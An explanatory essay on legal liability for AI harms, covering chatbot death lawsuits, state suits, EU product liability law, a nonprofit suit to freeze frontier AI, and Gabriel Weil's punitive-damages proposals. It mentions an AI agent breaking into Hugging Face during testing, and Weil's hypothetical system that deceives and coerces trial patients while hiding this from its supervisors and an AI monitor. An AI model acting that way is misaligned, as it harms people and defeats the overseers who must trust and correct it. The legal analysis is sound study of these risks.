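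The closest real case to the painkiller example concerns a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A court would have to decide whether the schedule was information, like the mushroom encyclopedia, or the output of a defective tool. The comparison with a book is less convincing here than for a general answer about doses, because the schedule was apparently written for one patient.

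### What do the state attorneys general claim?

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges in an 83-page complaint that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan reports that Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Calvert (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026) thinks the suit will give other plaintiffs a model to follow and show legislators what they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

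On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits. The main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim over the testing of autonomous agents, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in.

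A deception claim avoids many of the difficulties in the families' cases. Under a typical consumer-protection statute, a state can seek penalties for misleading statements without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused any particular death. But the state has to identify a statement that misled people. OpenAI's warnings about catastrophic AI may help OpenAI defend itself, unless the states can show that the company was much more reassuring about the app it was selling to families.

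States have also sued Character Technologies. Kentucky accuses it of unfair and deceptive practices, and Pennsylvania claims that the company's chatbots practice medicine without a license, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The claims in these suits, like those against OpenAI, are still allegations.

### Has a chatbot maker lost at trial?

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict against a chatbot maker over a user's death or injury. The clearest final judgment in a related case favored the developer. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown carelessness, and that he had suffered no loss. OpenAI's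 warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped it win, but they would help much less against a family whose child had come to trust the chatbot as a friend.

In July 2026, Google failed to get a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Like the ruling in *Garcia*, this one lets the case continue without deciding whether the plaintiff is right.

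Plaintiffs' lawyers take more encouragement from the social media cases. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those cases suggest that jurors will blame a company for designing an app to hold children's attention. Unlike a social network, a chatbot company can't blame other users for the harmful content, but it can point to conversations in which its product told the user to get help.

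### What did companies change after people sued them?

Character Technologies announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, as AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* notes. In November 2025, it barred users under eighteen from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and introduced them later in September 2025. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Pinkston (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature, which notifies someone the user has chosen when the user may need support.

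The timing suggests that the suits had some effect, but not how much. Companies rarely build a safety feature in a day, so Character Technologies had probably been working on its safety resources before Garcia filed, though it may have expected her to sue. It attributed its later ban on open-ended chats for minors to news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after users complained and four months before the Raines sued.

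The lawsuits themselves created some of the pressure from politicians. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to a US Senate committee in September 2025. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits high-profile cases with prompting chatbot bills in seven states that year. The organization supports the plaintiffs, but legislators plausibly acted partly because bereaved parents had put the details on public record. The suits probably led companies to introduce protections for children sooner than they otherwise would have. There is much less evidence about whether those protections have prevented deaths.

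### Which harms does product liability miss?

A product liability claim requires a product that the company has put into circulation. People harmed by a model that was stolen, or that a developer was only testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in, would therefore normally have to prove negligence. Some of the worst accidents that developers warn about could happen before a model goes on sale.

Strict product liability also mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so Allan Brooks may have trouble if a court treats a delusion without bodily injury as only emotional harm. It is also unclear whether a company that lets anyone download a model's weights for free has distributed a product commercially, particularly if it earns nothing from them.

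### What does European law do differently?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

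A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. If a victim shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction causes harm in ordinary use. This presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine but is stronger, because the company must then disprove the defect. A court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

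This doesn't entirely remove the distinction between a tool and a book. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose given by its chatbot is like the advice in that column. The victim would reply that the fault lay in the software that produced the dose. That reply should be easier to accept in Europe than in the United States, because the directive explicitly covers software.

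The directive covers death, bodily injury and medically recognized psychological harm, so it could help a user who developed a serious delusional disorder. It also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal data. But only individuals can claim, and not for property or data used exclusively for work, so Hugging Face could not claim. A company can avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, which again leaves out stolen models and many internal tests. It can usually also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defense.

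In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business hacked by an AI agent therefore still depends on its own country's ordinary law. French law allows claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law generally does not.

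## Can a court stop frontier AI development before a catastrophe?

Courts award damages only after somebody has suffered an injury. That is too late for the worst outcomes that frontier developers describe, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or pay damages. Someone who fears such a disaster can instead ask for an injunction, a court order that makes a defendant stop doing something or do it differently. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies.

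On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction that would freeze frontier AI development at five companies.

### What does a plaintiff need for an injunction?

The plaintiff must have standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. In federal court, the plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, an injury that the defendant causes and that the court can repair or prevent. Someone who merely thinks AI is bad for society has no standing to sue over it.

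An injury that hasn't happened yet must be concrete and near. The US Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that it must be "certainly impending", although the court has accepted a "substantial risk" in some cases. The plaintiff must also show that damages would be an inadequate remedy, as they would be for a death. The judge then weighs the harm the order would prevent against the harm it would do to the defendant and the public. To get a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending, a plaintiff generally also has to show a good chance of winning.

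The closest precedent for a lawsuit to prevent a global catastrophe concerns a particle accelerator. In 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American work on the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case. In 2010 an appeals court agreed, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing, even though the harm he feared was the destruction of the Earth.

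Plaintiffs suing AI developers have better evidence than Wagner did. The physicists at the collider had published a report explaining why it was safe, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology might kill everyone.

### Who is suing, and what do they want?

The four plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are represented by Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, the nonprofit that had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and two SpaceX companies.

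Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, so that each builds a better successor
- trying to build AI that equals or far exceeds human abilities
- putting advanced models into use even though they could cause a catastrophe
- running agents that break into other people's computers
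- running models that their developers might be unable to contain

Of these, only hacking clearly resembles an existing statutory crime, and the groups would again have to prove knowledge to establish it. No American statute forbids a company from building a superintelligence.

The groups want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had on the day of the complaint. The second would bar the companies from using AI systems to conduct or direct research on more capable ones without human control.

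When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response. Defendants in California normally have thirty days to respond after being served with the complaint. The companies will probably begin with a demurrer, the state's version of a motion to dismiss.

### Why not sue for negligence?

A negligence claim needs an injury that has already happened, and nobody has yet died in the kind of catastrophe the groups fear. The duty of care also rarely covers purely financial loss, which is the only loss the groups are likely to have suffered.

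California's Unfair Competition Law avoids both problems. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a judge can issue an injunction against a company that only proposes to engage in one. Breaking almost any other law makes a practice unlawful. "Unfair" can cover conduct that no other law forbids, and courts disagree about how to test for it. One common test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, which is close to the Hand formula. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) notes that the nonprofits rely on both the "unlawful" and "unfair" parts of the statute.

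The law doesn't provide damages, so a trial lawyer can't take a third of an award. However, California courts can make a losing defendant pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who has won an important benefit for the public. Plaintiffs who quote the companies' most alarming statements have to persuade a judge, because these cases have no jury.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice in order to have standing. The groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

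That may be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time helping members respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. The state's Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss of money or property, provided the association hadn't spent the time on the lawsuit itself. But a year later, when doctors' groups challenged the rules on an abortion pill, the US Supreme Court held that an organization can't create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. The four nonprofits therefore have a strong reason to prefer a state court.

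The companies could reply that a group that exists to campaign about AI diverts no resources by doing so. That reply would be stronger against the Alliance for Secure AI than against the other plaintiffs, and a suit can usually proceed if one plaintiff has standing. EconoTimes reports that the complaint describes how Irreplaceable in particular shifted its resources.

If the groups have standing, it will be because of money they have already spent, so they don't have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent just to get into court. They will still have to persuade the judge that the danger is serious enough to justify a freeze.

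### How do the groups use the companies' warnings?

In a damages suit, a plaintiff uses a company's warnings mainly to prove what the company knew. The four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, also want the court to accept the warnings as true. After summarizing executives' statements about extinction and loss of control, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The hearsay exception for a party's own statements allows them to use the warnings this way.

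Anthropic's statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident also helps the groups seeking to stop development. If neither the company nor its insurers could pay for the harm, damages are an inadequate remedy. This should be the easiest of the points the groups have to prove.

The warnings are weaker evidence that disaster is near. Dario Amodei's 25% estimate has no date. His warning that agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months would help the groups more, but the companies could answer that he was warning about what AI might be able to do, not predicting that their own models would do it.

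### Why do lawyers doubt that such a suit can succeed?

Two months before the nonprofits sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were wary of the idea that someone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. There are several legal reasons to be wary.

The catastrophe would happen only if a company built a far more capable model, the model acted against its makers' wishes or helped someone who wanted to do harm, and every safeguard failed. The groups reply that the early events in this sequence have already occurred, citing the Hugging Face break-in and reports that frontier companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which models acted without human intervention.

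Those incidents are good evidence that the companies don't fully control their agents, but much weaker evidence that the next model will kill people, since most did little damage. Hetzscholdt finds the groups' evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for this particular injunction is much harder to make. He also objects that the groups tend to assume people can't control a system they don't fully understand. People fly in aircraft and take drugs whose behavior nobody can predict completely, because tests and monitoring keep the risk tolerable. The comparison helps the companies only if their controls are as good, and the break-ins suggest that they aren't.

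A halt also might not reduce the risk. Suppose a one-year halt cost the public $300 billion in delayed medicines and other benefits, and the feared disaster would cause $100 trillion in harm. The halt would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. If researchers used the year to find better ways of controlling AI, the halt might easily achieve that. If the companies resumed where they had stopped, it would postpone the danger by a year. If less careful companies overtook them in the meantime, the halt could increase the risk.

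By suing five developers together, the groups partly answer the usual excuse that a rival would have released the same thing. An order could even help executives who want to slow down but fear antitrust law. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit in which plaintiffs accuse several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Stopping under a court order is much safer for companies than agreeing among themselves to stop. But a California judge can't bind Chinese laboratories, and President Trump has favored rapid development partly to stay ahead of them, as Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) notes.

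Many judges would also think that a decision of this size belongs to legislators. California's legislature has passed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks but doesn't forbid developers from building more capable models. Courts can't use the Unfair Competition Law to prohibit what the legislature has clearly permitted. The groups could fairly reply that requiring a safety plan doesn't amount to permitting everything the company does afterward.

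In a message that Sommer (2026) reposted, Public Citizen says it is asking the court only to apply existing law. It also quotes Platkin as saying it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe in any respect. That is wrong as a general statement, because every ladder and most medicines are unsafe in some respect. The groups' better argument is that frontier AI, unlike a ladder, threatens people who have never used it.

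### Could public nuisance law do better?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a whole community's health, safety or comfort, such as factory smoke that fills a town. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating one through past incidents and the danger of future harm. Creating a public nuisance is a misdemeanor in California, so the groups can also present it as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

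Courts have occasionally stopped a nuisance before it hurt anyone. In the 1970s, SCA Services buried toxic waste at a site in Wilsonville, Illinois, partly above an abandoned coal mine. The company had state permits. The village sued, and experts testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could leak or explode. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up and remove the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in 1981 because it thought serious harm was highly probable.

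One of the Illinois judges, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but thought a court should require less probability when the possible harm is more severe. Under his test, the nonprofits could win by proving a small chance of a very large disaster, while the majority's test would probably defeat them. Even under Ryan's test, they would need experts who could explain how these companies' next models might cause the disaster, as the village's experts explained what could happen to the waste.

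Governments can bring nuisance claims more easily than private groups can. A private plaintiff must ordinarily have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, but a state attorney general need not. Rob Bonta's nuisance suit against OpenAI therefore starts from a stronger position than the nonprofits' suit. It could still fail, because some courts refuse to apply nuisance law to companies that make lawful products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

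### Could a judge define and supervise a halt?

An injunction has to be clear enough for the defendant to know what would break it. An order against "more capable" models would be unclear, because a new model may be better at biology and worse at conversation, and a company can make an old model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to think. Each company would also have a different limit, so the order would forbid the others to catch up with the leader.

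A judge could instead limit the computing power used for training, which is easier to measure. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so the limit would restrict developers less over time.

The ban on AI-directed research has the same weakness. If an engineer tells a model to design and run fifty experiments overnight, then picks the best result in the morning, it is hard to say who directed the research.

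Judges can hire expert help. After Microsoft settled an antitrust case with the US government, a federal court supervised the company from 2002 to 2011 with the aid of a committee of software experts, who could inspect its source code and interview its staff. A similar committee could read an AI company's training logs. But Microsoft had agreed to the arrangement and was free to keep developing Windows.

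California judges may also refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would force them to do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court refused to police staffing levels in nursing homes, partly because a state agency could do it better. The nonprofits can reply that no agency has the power to halt a dangerous training run, so nobody else will act if the court doesn't.

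A Dutch case shows that a court can accept an environmental group's basic argument and still refuse to set a limit. Dutch law makes it easier for such groups to sue in the public interest, and in 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the carbon emissions connected with its business by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024, and the campaigners took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no scientific agreement on the percentage a single company should cut. It also doubted that making Shell sell less fuel would help, since other companies could sell it instead. AI companies could make both arguments against a cap on capability.

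### What would a narrower order look like?

Some states have asked for less than a freeze. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If "ensure" means "guarantee", that order would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model is aligned.

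A judge would find it much easier to control how companies run dangerous tests. An order could require a developer to:

- keep agents off the live internet while it tests their hacking ability with safeguards switched off
- run a separate monitor that stops the test if an agent gets out
- preserve complete logs and notify any outside victim within 24 hours
- let an independent expert check compliance and report to the court

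The Hugging Face break-in directly supports such an order. The harm has happened once, it could plausibly happen again, and an expert can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet. The burden on developers would be moderate, since they can test many skills on copies of real websites, although some agents will behave differently on a copy. The order would do little about a model that the company had already released, or about a terrorist who asked a model for help.

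OpenAI might argue that such an order is no longer necessary. After Florida filed its motion, the company said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It later said that it had resumed on October 1 and now runs frontier training without live internet access. Courts can refuse an injunction when the defendant has reformed and is unlikely to repeat the conduct. But a company can reverse its own policy whenever a competitor gets ahead, unless a court order requires it to get the judge's permission first.

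## Would the threat of damages make developers safer?

A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them, even if nobody has sued it yet. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that this makes liability the best foundation for governing advanced AI. He starts from the fact that a developer collects the revenue from a model while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on others a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates it pay.

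A tax does this well for climate change. Each ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil thinks AI is closer to the opposite case. The danger a training run adds is hard to measure, but victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular model and sue its developer.

### How does paying for harm change a company's decisions?

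The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the theory behind this argument. In the simplest model in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The expected total cost to society is x + p(x)h. If the company must pay h after every accident, it faces the same expected cost, so the spending on precautions that minimizes its own cost also minimizes society's.

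Suppose that without pharmacists to check its chatbot's dosage answers, a company has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, or $5 million on average. One round of checking costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 0.4%, which brings the total cost of checking and expected harm to $4 million. A second round raises that total to $4.5 million. A strictly liable company therefore pays for only one round, which is also what the Hand formula requires. Under negligence the company makes the same choice, because one round counts as reasonable care and it then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

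But a court needs to know much less under strict liability. It has to measure the harm, but it doesn't have to find out what pharmacists cost or how many errors they would catch, and a regulator doesn't have to work this out in advance. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) adds that liability doesn't require people to agree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators who think the danger is imaginary will not vote for expensive tests. A rule that developers pay for the harm they cause would cost the companies little if those legislators are right and a great deal if they are wrong.

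But the company's own estimate of the risk still matters. If its managers believe the chance of harm is 0.1% when it is really 1%, they see an expected cost of only $500,000 and skip the check. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that liability could leave AI development to the companies that most underestimate the risk, since those that judge it correctly would hold back. They compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overvalued the prize.

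### When is liability better than regulation?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares liability with safety regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

The best argument for liability in AI is that developers understand their models better than any agency does. Weil adds that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but bad at making them discover new ones, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. He also thinks that developers who expect to pay for their accidents will probably take any precaution that is clearly worth its cost, even if no rule requires it. This is true only if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and Weil accepts that existing law doesn't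 make them pay for all of it.

One reason damages deter too little is that many injurers are never sued. Shavell (2008), in a dictionary entry also called *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard correction, which is to divide the damages by the probability of being held liable. If only one victim in four discovers which company was responsible and sues, each who sues should receive four times the harm. Ordinary compensatory damages are not adjusted this way.

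Even then, some harms would escape liability. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that hurts people. Meta's decision contributed to the injuries, but no court would make Meta pay for them. Weil accepts that this may justify regulating open release directly. Election interference is another harm that would escape liability, because it rarely injures any particular person in a way that tort law recognizes.

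Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. Regulation may still be more expensive overall, because regulators have to inspect companies that would never have hurt anyone, while lawsuits normally follow an injury.

Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. In a related paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly would use tort law to fill the gap in AI regulation until legislators pass proper safety rules, and to supplement those rules afterward. Weil would rely mainly on liability, so he has to address whether developers could pay damages.

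### What if the harm is larger than the company?

Someone who can't pay the full damages is judgment-proof. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.6% to 0.5%. It would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But if the developer has only $1 trillion to lose, the precaution lowers its expected liability by 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. A strictly liable company that considered only its own losses would not take the precaution.

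Even $1 trillion probably overstates what an AI company could pay in damages. Much of its value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which would collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims needed the money. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair.

Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival. But those reasons exist without tort law, and the threat of damages adds little to them when the harm would be many times what the company owns.

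### Can punitive damages charge for a disaster that has not happened?

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a small accident in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would owe damages for having run the larger risk as well as for the actual injuries.

Weil's main example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so he would award each of the hundred participants $20 million in punitive damages.

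This calculation ignores the fact that, before the trial began, the company didn't know the system would reveal its faults through an accident like this. If the chance of such an accident was 10%, a $2 billion award means the company expected to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the company take the whole risk into account.

Weil's more exact formula can make this correction. It appears in Weil (2024), *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

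S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages. C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm from the company's conduct for which victims could sue. The last fraction adjusts for how closely this kind of injury is connected with the catastrophic risk.

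Suppose N is $100 million, and there is a 1% chance of a smaller accident that would do $1 million of harm to each of fifty people. The expected suable harm is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. Each victim's $1 million in damages is twice that, so if the last fraction is 1, each receives $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $10 billion. The company has a 1% chance of paying this, so it expects to pay $100 million, which equals the catastrophic risk it created. Weil also suggests at one point that a jury could measure C<sub>T</sub> by the harm the system actually did. That would reduce the total to $100 million and the company's expected payment to $1 million.

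The last fraction is meant to keep companies from preventing only small accidents while leaving the large danger untouched. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the company takes precautions against the plaintiff's injury, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average across all injuries that people can sue over. If halving the chance of the injury also halves the catastrophic risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If halving it reduces the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>P</sub> would probably be low for wrong advice about painkillers, since better medical data would fix it without making an AI takeover less likely. It would be high for an injury caused by a system that deceives its monitor.

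#### The constitutional limit

Courts now award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil wants them available after ordinary negligence or even when the company was careful. He admits that there is no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that never happened. He thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make the change, but any statute they passed would still have to comply with the Constitution.

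*State Farm v. Campbell* began with a fatal road accident in Utah in 1981. Curtis Campbell's insurer, State Farm, turned down offers to settle for the $50,000 limit of his policy and assured him his assets were safe. A jury then held him liable for more than $185,000. Campbell sued State Farm for its handling of the claim, and Utah's Supreme Court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court threw out the punitive award. It said few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, but allowed exceptions when especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss. Utah's Supreme Court later reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

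In Weil's drug trial, the punitive damages are two hundred times the compensation. If they were nine times the compensation, the participants would receive $90 million between them, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion risk.

Weil can point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. The defendant had tried to cheat the plaintiff out of oil and gas royalties, and several justices considered how much the plaintiff would have lost if the scheme had worked. But that loss would have been the plaintiff's own, while nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on people who aren't part of the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming such people. This seems a more serious obstacle than the ratio limit,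 where the court left room for exceptions.

A legislature might avoid the problem by taxing the expected harm in advance. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm couldn't pay for the damage, but it could pay a $10,000 tax on the risk. A developer with $1 trillion that runs a 0.6% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe could similarly pay a $60 billion tax. It would then have reason to spend $5 billion on a precaution that cut the tax by $10 billion.

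Weil rejects a tax on AI risk because he thinks the risk is too hard to measure, yet the punitive damages he proposes require much the same measurement. He replies that every policy depends on an estimate of the risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, with experts to explain the failure.

#### Can a jury estimate the risk?

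Weil suggests listing the paths by which a system might cause a catastrophe and testing for each. Evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is able to cause a catastrophe by that path, then the probability that it would do so if able. If these are 10% and 1%, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that path contributes $1 billion to N. Adding up the contributions gives a minimum for N, because the evaluators may have missed some paths.

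The jury has to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when deciding to train or deploy the system. Weil therefore says that the accident may help experts choose which dangers to study, but must not change their estimates of how likely those dangers were. Jurors who had just heard how the system deceived a hundred patients would find that difficult.

The estimates would also vary enormously. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in a thousand. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance of happening, the award would be $1 billion under the first estimate and $1 trillion under the second. The second award would bankrupt the company, so its survival would depend on which expert the jury believed.

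The award may also be too large for the developer to pay. A $60 billion catastrophic risk combined with a 1% chance of a smaller accident implies a $6 trillion award, which the developer could no more pay than it could pay for the catastrophe. The chance of the smaller accident would have to be at least 6% for the award to stay within the developer's $1 trillion. Weil's proposal therefore works best for dangers that usually give a warning. A capable system that behaved perfectly until it could seize control would give none. In a reply to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), Weil accepted that his proposal would not work very well if the people making decisions expected such warnings to be rare.

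### Could developers be made to buy insurance?

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities. A company could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or investors to provide the money instead. This would give a veto to someone more cautious than the developer. It would also make the developer pay for risk immediately, even if its managers thought nothing would go wrong.

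Shavell's analysis suggests that compulsory insurance works if insurers can see what precautions a customer takes and charge accordingly. A policy covering the whole $10 trillion catastrophe would cost at least $60 billion at a 0.6% risk and $50 billion at 0.5%, so the developer would take the $5 billion precaution to get the lower price. If insurers can't see precautions, compulsory insurance can make matters worse, because the customer no longer loses much by being careless.

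No insurer could sell that policy, as Anthropic's warning to investors implies. If the law required only $100 billion of cover, the precaution would lower a fair premium from $600 million to $500 million, and the developer would again have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on it. An insurer might still require cheaper precautions as a condition of the policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers often act as unofficial regulators in this way, though some scholars think their influence is overstated.

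Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, standard wording from the data company Verisk has allowed insurers to leave harm from generative AI out of general business cover. Other insurers sell cover for AI risk. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools in 2025. These policies mostly protect businesses against ordinary errors, and their limits are tiny compared with the losses a catastrophe would cause.

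#### The nuclear model

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer no more than $60 million of cover for a reactor, and companies would not build one without protection against larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance, committed the government to another $500 million, and capped liability at the total.

The industry has since taken over the government's share. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, so the operators have never had to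 make these contributions.

Weil thinks this is a bad model for AI. It guarantees victims of a moderate accident some compensation, but the public bears the cost of the worst accidents. He finds that tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. They don't know how to do that for a very capable AI system, so he wants its developer to bear as much of the extreme risk as possible.

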